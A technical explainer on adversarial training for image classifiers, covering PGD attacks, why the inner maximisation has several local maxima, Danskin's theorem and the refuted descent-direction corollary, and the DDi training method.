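# Multiple local maxima, PGD and the nonsmooth loss in adversarial training

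## Adversarial training as a maximisation inside a minimisation

Adversarial training is a method for making machine learning models, most often image classifiers, resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make the model get them wrong. Each training step attacks the model and fits it to the attacked inputs instead of the clean ones. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) still describes it as the de facto approach to the problem.

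The standard form of the method comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, it classified 95.2% of the test images correctly, but only 3.5% once an attacker could shift each colour value by about 3% of its range. The share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack is called its robust accuracy. Adversarial training raised the robust accuracy to 45.8% and lowered the accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%.

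The most damaging alteration of an image depends on the model, so it changes as the model trains. Sometimes it changes abruptly, and then the gradient used in training can change abruptly too. Whether that happens depends on which alterations the attacker may make and on the procedure used to search for the most damaging one.

### The objective

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ of a network to lower a loss ℓ(θ, x), a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on the input x. (The loss also depends on the correct label, which stays the same throughout and which the notation here leaves out.) An attack uses the same loss the other way round. Lecture notes from MIT explain it in these terms: hold the parameters fixed, and search over the input for a small change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. Adversarial training puts the two searches together:

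minimise over θ the average, over all training inputs x, of [ the maximum of ℓ(θ, x + δ) over all allowed δ ]

The maximisation in the brackets is the inner problem, and the minimisation around it is the outer problem. The change δ is the attack, and x + δ is the adversarial example. If the value of the whole expression is close to zero, no allowed attack does much damage to any training input. Mądry and colleagues wanted the formulation to give this guarantee. It holds because the inner problem takes the maximum loss, which is small only if the loss is small for every allowed attack, including those nobody has tried.

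A CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A common rule lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, up or down. Most code divides colour values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and the limit then becomes ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The inner problem is to find the permitted version of this photograph on which the current network has the highest loss for the label "cat". The outer problem is to find parameters for which even the highest-loss version of each training image has a low loss.

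### Norms and budgets

The limit ε is the budget, and its meaning depends on how we measure the size of an attack. The rule above uses the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single number. The other common choice is the L2 norm, or ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

With only two numbers to change, the difference between the two norms can be drawn on paper, with the original image at the centre, the change to the first number on the horizontal axis and the change to the second on the vertical. The attacks with L2 norm at most ε fill a disc of radius ε, and those with L-infinity norm at most ε fill a square with sides of length 2ε. In 3,072 dimensions the disc becomes a ball and the square becomes a box with 2 to the power of 3,072 corners.

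*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) compares defences on CIFAR-10 using an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5. Researchers choose such values so that the correct label should stay the same everywhere inside the set. The two sets allow rather different attacks. An attack at a corner of the L-infinity box changes all 3,072 numbers in the image by 8/255, which puts it at an L2 distance of about 1.74 from the original, far outside the L2 ball. An L2 attack can change a single number by 0.5, half its range, which the box forbids.

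### Projected gradient descent

For a neural network there is no formula for the worst attack, so training relies on a search. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is slightly confusing, because the search climbs: it is descent on the negative of the loss. For the L-infinity box, each step is

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign( ∇δ ℓ(θ, x + δ) ) )

where α is the step size of the attack and "clip" returns every entry to the range from −ε to ε. In their CIFAR-10 experiments Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. One run goes as follows.

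1. Start. The program picks δ uniformly at random inside the box. Say that one particular colour value begins with a change of +3.
2. Input gradient. The program computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the 3,072 numbers, at the current point x + δ and with θ fixed. This costs about as much as computing an ordinary training gradient.
3. Sign. It keeps only the sign of each entry, so a colour value with a huge influence on the loss and one with a tiny influence count the same.
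4. Step. It moves every number by α in the direction of its sign. If the sign for our colour value is positive, the change goes from +3 to +5.
5. Clipping. It cuts back any entry that has left the box. After two more positive signs our colour value would stand at +9, and clipping returns it to +8. It stays there until its sign turns negative.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat from the new point. Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps because they make it simpler to set the step size. Sign steps also suit the shape of the box. If the loss were a linear function of δ, the best attack would push every number to its limit in the direction of its gradient's sign, which is a corner of the box. A single sign step of size ε from the clean image is the older fast gradient sign method. PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each, which helps when the loss is curved. Seven steps of size 2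 cannot always cross the box, which is 16 wide, so a number that starts at −8 can get no further than +6.

The program then freezes the attack it has found, written δ̂, and updates the parameters as though x + δ̂ were an ordinary training image:

θ ← θ − γ ∇θ ℓ(θ, x + δ̂)

where γ is the step size of training. In practice the gradient is an average over a batch of images, each with its own attack. The update treats δ̂ as a constant, although a slightly different θ would have led PGD to a slightly different attack, or to a very different one. Feng and Paudice follow the same convention when they measure the curvature of the loss in the parameters, because differentiating through the whole attack would be prohibitively expensive. If δ̂ is the true maximum, a classical result called Danskin's theorem justifies the shortcut. Once the parameters have moved, the program discards δ̂, and the next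 time this image comes up PGD begins again from a new random start.

### Smooth functions, kinks and jumps

One-line functions are enough to define the optimisation terms that often come up in this subject. The argument is δ when a term concerns the attack and θ when it concerns the parameters.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concave | A straight line between two points of the graph never runs above the graph | −δ² |
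| Global maximum | No allowed point has a higher value | δ = 1, for δ² + δ/2 with δ between −1 and 1 |
| Local maximum | No nearby allowed point has a higher value | δ = −1, for the same function |
| Lipschitz | The value changes by at most a constant times the change in the argument | 3θ, with constant 3 |
| Smooth | The gradient is Lipschitz | θ², whose gradient 2θ has constant 2 |
| Kink | The value is continuous but the gradient jumps | max(0, θ) at θ = 0 |
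| Jump | The value itself is discontinuous | 0 for negative θ and 1 otherwise, at θ = 0 |

If the inner problem were concave over a ball or a box, every local maximum would be global, so a climbing search could not get stuck at a lower one. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) proves the equivalent result for minimisation, that every local minimum of a convex function is global. The loss of a neural network is not concave in its input, so it can have a local maximum like the one at δ = −1 in the table, where the value is 0.5, compared with 1.5 at the far end of the interval.

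Lipschitz and smooth are easy to mix up, because a smooth function is defined as one whose gradient is Lipschitz. The function max(0, θ) is Lipschitz but not smooth, because it has a kink at 0. The function θ² is smooth, but it is not Lipschitz on the whole line because its slope grows without limit.

"Smooth" also changes meaning from paper to paper. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) uses it as the table does. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) requires only a continuous gradient. Chewi warns that mathematicians also use the word for functions with derivatives of every order. The function |θ|^1.5 is smooth by the second definition but not the first, because its gradient is continuous everywhere but no constant bounds how fast the gradient changes near zero.

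Xie and colleagues were concerned with kinks that come from the ReLU function, max(0, θ), which many networks use as a building block. Its gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at θ = 0, so a network built from ReLUs has kinks in its loss even on clean images. The kinks caused by a change of attack are additional and can occur even in a network without ReLUs.

### The descent lemma

Optimisers care about the Lipschitz constant of the gradient because it says how long a step they can safely take. Suppose a function f is smooth and its gradient has Lipschitz constant L. Then f lies below a parabola that touches it at the current point:

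f(θ′) ≤ f(θ) + ∇f(θ) · (θ′ − θ) + (L/2) ‖θ′ − θ‖²

Now let θ′ be the result of a gradient step of size γ. The middle term becomes −γ‖∇f(θ)‖² and the last becomes +(γ²L/2)‖∇f(θ)‖², which gives the descent lemma in the form stated by Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*:

f(θ − γ∇f(θ)) ≤ f(θ) − γ (1 − γL/2) ‖∇f(θ)‖²

If γ is below 2/L, the bracket is positive and the step lowers f unless the gradient is already zero. For f(θ) = θ², L is 2, so the limit is γ = 1. A step with γ = 1 goes from θ to −θ and leaves f unchanged, and a longer step increases f.

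No such L exists at a kink. For example, the gradient of |θ| is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. Two points on either side of zero can be arbitrarily close while their gradients still differ by 2, so no constant bounds the ratio of the gradient difference to the distance between the points. In training, a gradient step can therefore overshoot the minimum and increase the loss. With |θ| as the loss, a gradient step of size γ from θ = γ/4 lands at −3γ/4 and triples the function's value. Making γ smaller doesn't prevent this, because the same thing happens closer to zero.

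The lemma gives a sufficient condition, so training can still work when the condition doesn't hold. For example, gradient steps on |θ| work well far from zero. Kanai and colleagues point out that it is enough for the gradient to be Lipschitz on the set of parameters whose loss is no higher than at the start of training. The lemma also assumes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from random batches, so a step can increase the loss even when the loss is smooth.

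### The exact loss and the PGD loss

Two different functions of θ go by the name "adversarial loss" in this literature. For one training input, they are

φ(θ) = the maximum of ℓ(θ, x + δ) over all allowed δ

ψ(θ) = ℓ(θ, x + δ̂(θ)), where δ̂(θ) is the attack that PGD returns

The training loss is the average of φ or ψ over all inputs. The exact adversarial loss φ appears in the objective and in most theorems, while a training run records ψ. Since PGD always returns an allowed attack, ψ can never exceed φ, and it may be much lower. Strictly, ψ is a function of θ only once we fix the random start and the number of steps, because a different start can give a different loss at the same parameters.

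The true maximum loss φ can differ from ψ, the loss at the point PGD finds. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) considers an inner problem that, at θ = 1, amounts to maximising max(x′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1. The maximum is at x′ = 1, but the function is flat at zero for negative x′, so a PGD run that starts there never moves. Suppose the full loss is max(θx′, 0)², which agrees with this at θ = 1. Then φ is θ², and a gradient step on θ would lower it. But if PGD starts at a negative x′, both ψ and its gradient are zero for every positive θ, so training stops.

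It is harder to say how much this matters for real networks, because nobody can compute φ for a large one. Croce and colleagues note that exact robust accuracy is NP-hard to compute even for single-layer networks, and that an attack gives only an upper bound on it, since a better attack may succeed on an image where PGD fails. Mądry and colleagues' measurements show that this bound can be loose. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of test images correctly against a seven-step attack like the one used in training, but 45.8% against twenty steps, so the shorter attack missed a successful perturbation for at least 4.2% of the images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 93.2% against 40 steps and one start to 89.3% against 100 steps and 20 starts.

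The two functions also differ in continuity. If the loss is Lipschitz in θ with the same constant for every attack, then so is φ, because a maximum cannot change faster than the steepest of the functions it is taken over. So φ may have kinks, but it has no jumps. However, ψ can jump even then, because a tiny change in θ can send PGD to a different local maximum with a different loss.

Most authors know about the gap and use PGD anyway. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply, because PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly, but relies on the method's good results in practice. Kanai and colleagues prove their theorems for optimal attacks but run their neural network experiments with PGD. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes PGD training as an approximation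 to the worst-case problem and lists ways a model can look robust without being so, one of which is that the attack is too weak. A falling ψ may therefore mean either that the model has become harder to attack or that PGD has become worse at attacking it.

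## Why the inner problem has several local maxima

The inner problem is easy for a linear model with two classes. The perturbation affects the loss only through a weighted sum of its entries, and the loss increases with this sum. Any search that keeps climbing therefore ends at the global maximum, which also has a formula. Image classifiers have hidden units that switch on and off as the input changes, and they usually have more than two classes. Either difference is enough to create several local maxima.

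### Hidden units and competing classes

As long as an attack pushes no ReLU unit across its kink, where the unit switches on or off, the outputs of a ReLU network are linear in δ. Each crossing changes the slope. Take a two-class network with a single input number, whose loss increases with the score

s(δ) = max(0, δ + 1) − 2 max(0, δ) + 3 max(0, δ − 0.5)

where δ lies between −1 and 1. The score starts at 0 and rises with slope 1. At δ = 0 the second unit switches on and turns the slope to −1, and at δ = 0.5 the third unit turns it to +2. So the score has one peak at δ = 0, where it is 1, and another at δ = 1, where it is 1.5. Three quarters of the possible starting points lie below 0.5, and a search that climbs in small steps from any of them ends at the lower peak.

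The inner problem can also have several local maxima when the activation function is smooth. The softplus function, log(1 + e^z), is a smooth version of the ReLU, and with large enough weights it produces the same two peaks, slightly rounded.

Competing classes can create a second peak even without hidden units. A classifier computes a score for each class, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Suppose there are three classes and one input number. The correct class has logit 2 whatever the attack, wrong class A has logit 4δ, and wrong class B has logit −3δ. The loss is then

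ℓ(δ) = log(1 + e^(4δ − 2) + e^(−3δ − 2))

Without an attack (δ = 0), the model classifies the input correctly with a loss of 0.24. The loss rises to 2.13 at δ = 1, where the model predicts class A, and to 1.31 at δ = −1, where it predicts class B. The minimum between these two maxima is at about δ = −0.04, so 48% of random starts end at the lower maximum.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, describe the same situation geometrically. They first count an attack as maximal whenever it changes the predicted class. In practice the budget is much larger than the distance to the nearest decision boundary, so the set of allowed attacks can cross the boundary in several places. Each region on the far side then contains infinitely many maximal attacks. With cross-entropy, the loss varies within these regions, and they expect the pattern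 of maxima to be even more complicated.

A smaller budget makes the problem simpler. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows that a linear approximation predicts a model's outputs well near a data point. Mądry and colleagues noticed that for small budgets the loss is often linear enough for the one-step fast gradient sign method to find nearly the same attack as PGD. But the three-class example has a second peak even though all its logits are exactly linear. That peak disappears only when the budget falls to about 0.04, which puts the whole interval on one side of the valley.

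### Restarting PGD 100,000 times

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters in real networks. They ran PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from points drawn uniformly from the L-infinity box, against both normally and adversarially trained networks. In 20 runs on the same image, the loss levelled off after a few steps and ended at similar values, especially on CIFAR-10. They then ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of five images, continuing each run until its loss stopped rising. The final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers and were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

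Pairs of attacks were about as far apart in L2 distance as two random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, two random points are about 1.4 apart, while opposite corners of the box are about 3.5 apart. Some attacks pointed against the gradient at the unaltered image, as the attack at δ = −1 does in the three-class example.

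Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line between two maxima. It was convex, highest at the two ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle. A concave function cannot have such a dip. The loss along the whole line was still considerably higher than at a random point. The dip doesn't quite prove that the two ends are separate peaks, because they could both lie on a circular ridge. The straight line between two points on such a ridge also dips, but a path along the ridge connects them without losing height.

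In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher presented a similar comparison by a group at EPFL. The L2 distances between attacks from different starts were clearly above zero, and the attacks' losses on the same image clustered around a value much higher than the loss without an attack. Cevher concludes that the optimised attack is typically not unique. That conclusion is safer than a count of separate peaks, since attacks on the same ridge would also be some distance apart.

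*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different attack, which gradually alters an image by raising randomly chosen pixel values. Across 1,000 random seeds per image, different seeds led to different successful attacks, which the paper treats as evidence of many local optima. This inference is weaker than it looks because it assumes that every run reached a local optimum. A random search that stops early will end in different places even if there is only one optimum.

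The narrow range of final losses doesn't rule out a much higher maximum, because random starts can all miss it. If PGD reaches a certain peak from a share p of the box, then N random starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. For 100,000 starts and a peak that PGD reaches from one start in 100,000 on average, this probability is 37%. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated, much higher maxima may exist, but they conjecture that other gradient-based methods won't find significantly better maxima than PGD does.

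PGD may not sample the maxima evenly. Liang and colleagues compared Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adapts its step size, with a general-purpose solver for constrained problems. On 500 images from a subset of ImageNet, they measured how evenly each attack spread its changes over the image. For the same loss and norm, this evenness varied more among the general solver's attacks than among APGD's. Restarts of a single method may therefore miss some of the variety among the maxima.

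### Similar heights and different gradients

The PGD loss ψ(θ) depends only on the height of the peak that PGD reaches. If nearly all starts end at similar heights, a single run gives a fair estimate of the exact loss φ(θ), unless they all missed a higher peak. But the training update uses ∇θ ℓ(θ, x + δ̂), which depends on the perturbation δ̂ itself, so two equally high peaks can give very different updates.

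In the three-class example, let the two wrong classes, A and B, have logits aδ and −bδ, where a and b are parameters. If a and b are both 4, the attacks at δ = 1 and δ = −1 have the same loss, 2.13. The gradient with respect to (a, b) is about (0.88, 0) for the first attack and (0, 0.88) for the second. A training step against the first attack therefore lowers a but leaves the peak at δ = −1 almost unchanged. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same problem in language models, where a step that makes the model less sensitive to one attack may leave it less robust to other attacks on the same input.

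Two attacks can be far apart and still produce similar gradients. In a fully connected first layer, the gradient for the weights is the product of the input x + δ and an error signal that depends on the layers above. A CIFAR-10 image whose colour values average one half has an L2 norm of at least about 28, while an attack with a budget of 8/255 has a norm of at most 1.74. The input therefore barely changes from one attack to the next, and any large difference between the gradients has to come from the error signal. That signal can change a lot if the two attacks activate different hidden units or push towards different wrong classes. If they push towards the same class through the same units, the gradients may be almost equal even when the attacks are at right angles. The measurements from Mądry and colleagues and from Cevher cover losses and distances, so they don't show how large the gradient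 differences are in practice.

These differences matter because training normally uses one starting point per image. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several restarts per batch, since PGD picks a new starting point the next time the image is used. The new starting point may lead to a different maximum even if the parameters have barely changed.

### When PGD provably reaches a local maximum

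So far we have assumed that PGD reaches a local maximum. It could instead slow down near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still rises in some directions. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is unlikely in one setting.

Their network has one hidden layer of m softplus units, random weights as at the start of training, and a single output f. The loss is (y − f)², where y is the target value, and the attack must stay in an L2 ball of radius ε. PGD uses ordinary gradient steps here, without taking signs. For an input with d numbers, the theorem has three main conditions:

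- the width m is at least of order d^(5/2);
- the budget ε is at most of order 1/(log m)²;
- the step size α is below both ε² and a bound of order 1/(log m)².

Then, with high probability, PGD with step size α gets within a distance of order √α of a local maximum after at most order 1/α² steps. Dividing the step size by four halves the bound on the distance and multiplies the bound on the number of steps by 16. If the steps shrink suitably over time, PGD converges to the local maximum.

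Deng and colleagues' proof assumes that the error y − f stays away from zero everywhere in the ball, which is plausible for an untrained network. Inside the ball, the gradient never vanishes, so every step raises the loss and PGD cannot stop there. On the surface, PGD can stop only where the gradient is parallel to the radius. The proof shows that every such point is a local maximum or a local minimum, never a saddle point. It then shows that a search from a random start stays away from the minima, and uses standard arguments from convex optimization, adapted to maximization, to show that the search reaches a local maximum.

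According to a second theorem, the surface has only one local maximum, which is also the global one, if the budget is small enough. At a maximum, the gradient of f must point directly outward from the center of the ball. In a tiny ball the gradient has almost the same direction everywhere, so this can happen at only one place on the surface.

The theorem's conditions are far from practice. For a CIFAR-10 image, d^(5/2) is about 520 million hidden units, before any constant factor. The network also has a single output, so it lacks the competing wrong classes that created two peaks in the three-class example. The theorem assumes random weights, but training soon makes them nonrandom. In Deng and colleagues' simulations with two input numbers, small inputs gave a single maximum even when the budget was ten times the size of the input, but larger inputs gave many. On MNIST, they started PGD near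 points of lowest loss. It still escaped easily after a few epochs of adversarial training (passes through the training data), but escaping became significantly harder after many epochs. They expect the loss surface to become very complicated late in training, when their theorem no longer applies.

### How often one run misses a better attack

Researchers often check that PGD has converged by looking at whether its loss has levelled off. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, the loss levelled off within 20 steps from a single random start, with L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. This is evidence that more steps from the same start would add little, but another start might still reach a higher loss, because the curve levels off at low local maxima as well as high ones. To measure robustness, the study used three restarts and kept the worst result for each image.

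Mądry and colleagues tested longer runs and more starts separately on MNIST. Lengthening a single run from 40 steps to 100 lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, while using 20 starts of 40 steps each lowered it to 90.4%. So for at least 2.8% of the images, the single 40-step run failed to find an adversarial example but at least one of the 20 runs found one. This is compatible with the narrow range of final losses, because a small difference in loss is enough to change the prediction for an image near the decision boundary.

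More recent work finds that random restarts strengthen attacks by varying amounts. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attacked transformer-based image models from three random starts per input. The attack's success rate rose on all four datasets, but the comparison between model types stayed the same. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) found that restarts change the reported robustness only marginally, and that PGD with a fixed step size often beats APGD on newer architectures.

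Another way to look for better maxima is to aim at particular wrong classes. An untargeted attack moves away from the correct class in whatever direction raises the loss fastest. A targeted attack promotes one chosen wrong class. Researchers usually repeat it for several classes, so that each potential peak is searched for separately. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) compared the two on robust networks, using 100 steps. Two of its untargeted attacks maximise the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The table gives the robust accuracy of networks with the same architecture, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

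| Dataset and budget | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Untargeted, DLR | Untargeted, DLR with new early steps | Targeted, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| TinyImageNet, L-infinity 8/255 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.40% | 31.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 84.45% | 83.86% | 83.65% | 83.63% |

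On CIFAR-100 the targeted attack beats the cross-entropy attack by more than five points, but 4.5 of those points come from replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss while the attack stays untargeted. The gap therefore doesn't measure the share of images on which PGD got stuck at a low peak. *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023) gives an example of why the choice of loss can matter so much. Suppose the correct class is "dog". One attack leaves "dog" with a probability of 0.49 and gives "cat" 0.51, so the model is wrong. Another leaves "dog" with 0.26 and spreads the rest over three classes, none of which gets more than 0.25, so the model is still right. The cross-entropy is 0.71 for the first attack and 1.35 for the second. A perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would choose the second attack and fail to fool the model, which is one reason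 why *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) changes the inner objective.

The third attack in the table better shows how much the search itself misses. It begins with cross-entropy and a few steps that push the image away from the class in tenth place, then maximises the DLR as before. It has the same main objective and allowed attacks as the ordinary DLR attack and takes almost the same time, but robust accuracy falls by a further 0.2 to 1.1 points. Some of this drop may come from faster progress within the 100 steps, and the rest would come from reaching better maxima. On CIFAR-100, the new start brings the untargeted attack within 0.13 points of the targeted one, in 215 seconds instead of 1,241.

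Even the targeted attack misses some images. Al-Najjar and Jelasity used five restarts on another CIFAR-100 network, and the targeted attack left a robust accuracy of 44.51%. Adding the ordinary DLR attack lowered this to 44.31%, so on about 0.2% of the images, the ordinary attack succeeded where the targeted attack, which takes more computation, had failed.

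## The gradient of a maximum when several attacks tie

Each update in adversarial training uses the gradient of the loss at one attack. Suppose PGD always returns a global maximum of the inner problem. If only one attack reaches that maximum, the update uses the exact gradient of φ. If several attacks tie, φ may have no gradient at that point, and a descent step computed from just one of the tied attacks can increase φ, no matter how short the step is.

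### Danskin's theorem

J. M. Danskin published the relevant theorem in the 1960s, in work on the allocation of weapons. It concerns directional derivatives. The directional derivative of φ at θ along h is the rate at which φ changes as the parameters start to move from θ in the direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = the limit of [ φ(θ + th) − φ(θ) ] / t as t falls to 0

Because t is always positive, the function has separate derivatives in the directions h and −h. For |θ| at θ = 0, both are +1, since the function rises on either side.

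The version that Mądry and colleagues use has three premises:

- the set of allowed attacks is compact, as the L2 ball and the L-infinity box are;
- for every allowed attack, the loss is differentiable in θ;
- the gradient ∇θ ℓ(θ, x + δ) is continuous in θ and δ together.

Under these premises φ has a derivative in every direction, with the value

φ′(θ; h) = the maximum of h · ∇θ ℓ(θ, x + δ*) over all attacks δ* with the highest loss at θ

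The proof bounds the slope of φ in the direction h from below and above. For the lower bound, take any attack δ* that maximises the loss at θ. Its loss equals φ at θ and is at most φ at θ + th, so φ rises at least as fast as the loss at δ*. For the upper bound, let δₜ be a best attack at θ + th. Its loss equals φ there and is at most φ at θ, so φ rises by no more than the loss at δₜ does. As t shrinks to 0, the attacks δₜ approach the set of maximisers at θ by compactness, and the bound holds in the limit because the gradient is continuous.

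If the maximiser is unique, the formula has only one candidate, so φ′(θ; h) = h · g for every h, where g is the gradient of the loss at that attack. This derivative is linear in h and φ is Lipschitz near θ, so φ is differentiable at θ with gradient g. The best attack changes with θ, but this change has no first-order effect on φ, so the training update can treat the attack as a constant.

Papers often leave out the uniqueness condition. For example, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* gives the theorem as an equality between the gradient of the maximum and the gradient at the optimum.

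### The corollary and its error

Mądry and colleagues also tried to cover ties. Their Corollary A.2 states that, for any maximiser δ̄ with nonzero gradient g = ∇θ ℓ(θ, x + δ̄), −g is a descent direction for φ, meaning that a short enough step along −g lowers φ. The proof has four steps.

1. Put h = g into Danskin's formula. Then φ′(θ; g) is the largest inner product between g and the gradient of any tied attack.
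2. Since δ̄ is itself one of the tied attacks, this maximum is at least g · g = ‖g‖².
3. Since g is nonzero, ‖g‖² is positive, so φ rises along +g.
4. Therefore φ falls along −g.

The first three steps are correct. The fourth would follow if φ were differentiable, because reversing the direction would then reverse the sign of the derivative. At a kink it need not. The derivative that the corollary needs is

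φ′(θ; −g) = the maximum of −g · gᵢ = −(the minimum of g · gᵢ)

where gᵢ runs over the gradients of all tied attacks. This is negative only if g has a positive inner product with every one of them, or in other words makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with each. A single tied attack whose gradient is at 90 degrees or more to g is enough to break the claim.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refutes the corollary. Cevher, a co-author, marks the corollary as "proven wrong!" in the lecture slides for *Mathematics of Data* (2023), and adds that −g is sure to be a descent direction only when the maximiser is unique.

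The same argument does work for a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) considers attacks that minimise a loss, so the derivative is the smallest of the inner products instead of the largest. The paper proves that the derivative along −g is therefore at most −‖g‖², whatever the other minimisers are. Lowering one of the tied losses is enough to lower the minimum, but not the maximum, which falls only when all of them do.

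### Two tied attacks

The counterexample to the corollary is the loss θδ with δ between −1 and 1, whose maximum over δ is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every attack gives a loss of zero, so all of them tie. The loss at δ = 1 has gradient 1 in θ, which is nonzero, so by the corollary a step in the direction −1 should lower φ. But for every step size γ > 0, the step moves θ from 0 to −γ and raises φ from 0 to γ.

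One could object that θ = 0 is already the minimum of |θ|, so no direction could have lowered φ there. The next example doesn't have this excuse. Let two attacks have losses θ₁ + θ₂ and −2θ₁ + θ₂, so that

φ(θ) = max(θ₁ + θ₂, −2θ₁ + θ₂)

At the origin both losses are zero, and their gradients are (1, 1) for the first attack and (−2, 1) for the second. Training against the first attack means a step along −(1, 1), which changes the first loss at rate −2 and the second at rate (−2)(−1) + (1)(−1) = +1, so φ rises at rate 1. Training against the second attack means a step along −(−2, 1) = (2, −1), which lowers the second loss at rate 5 but raises the first at rate 1, so φ again rises at rate 1. Along (0, −1), however, both losses fall at rate 1, and so does φ.

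The direction (0, −1) comes from a general method: step along −v, where v is the shortest vector in the convex hull of the tied attacks' gradients. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of these gradients, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Here it is the line segment from (1, 1) to (−2, 1), and its shortest vector is (0, 1), with weight 2/3 on the first gradient and 1/3 on the second.

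The recipe works because moving a little way from v towards any gradient g in the hull gives another point in the hull, which cannot be shorter than v. This requires g · v ≥ ‖v‖², so every tied loss falls along −v at a rate of at least ‖v‖². No other direction of the same length lowers φ faster, because Danskin's maximum, taken over the whole hull, always includes v. If v is zero, no direction lowers φ to first order. This happens for |θ| at θ = 0, where the hull is the interval from −1 to 1.

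A plain average of the gradients is less reliable. It happens to work in the example, where the average is (−0.5, 1) and a step along its negative lowers φ at rate 0.5. But if the second gradient were (−4, 1), the average would be (−1.5, 1), and stepping against it would increase the first loss, and hence φ, at rate 0.5.

Competing classes can produce the same failure. In the earlier three-class classifier with a = b = 4, the gradients of the two tied attacks are, to four decimal places, (0.8805, −0.0003) and (−0.0003, 0.8805), so the angle between them is slightly more than 90 degrees. The small negative entries arise because raising one wrong class's logit slightly lowers the other's probability. A step against the first attack's gradient lowers that attack's loss at a rate of 0.78 but raises φ at a rate of about 0.0005. A step against the shortest vector, about (0.44, 0.44), lowers both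 losses at a rate of 0.39.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues turned the recipe into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). The set of tied attacks can be infinite, so DDi uses a sample of M attacks per image. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* gives the procedure in formulas, which are summarized below.

1. Run PGD M times on every image in the batch, from different starting points.
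2. For each m from 1 to M, compute the gradient of the average batch loss in θ, using the m-th attack on every image. This gives M gradients.
3. Find the weights, nonnegative and adding up to 1, for which the weighted average of the M gradients is shortest.
4. Divide this vector by its length, and take a training step along its negative.

The third step is a small quadratic problem that needs only the inner products between the M gradients. The attacks take most of the computation, so an update takes roughly M times as much as one in ordinary PGD training.

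The guarantee also weakens when a batch has many images. Two images with ten tied attacks each give 100 combinations, and a batch of 128 such images gives 10^128. Danskin's formula for the batch loss covers all of these combinations, while DDi mixes only M of them. A direction that lowers the loss for each of the M sampled combinations could still raise it for another.

Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD on CIFAR-10. In networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages over the batch), DDi raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable. With ReLUs and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and they acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why. The theory leaves out both components. ReLUs break its assumption that the loss is differentiable, and batch normalisation,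 when it uses the current batch's averages, makes the loss on one image depend on the attacks on the others. In a seminar talk, Cevher described an ablation that added batch normalisation, ReLUs and momentum back, and suggested that more manual tuning might improve DDi.

Results on text are a reason for caution about step 4. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* applied DDi to a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Against an attack that substitutes words, its accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 20.4% for an ordinarily trained model. But the DDi model assigned nearly 100% probability to its predictions, and these probabilities hardly changed when the attack tried a substitution, so the search had little information for choosing among substitutions. When the attacker divided the logits by a suitable constant before searching, accuracy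 fell to 23.1%.

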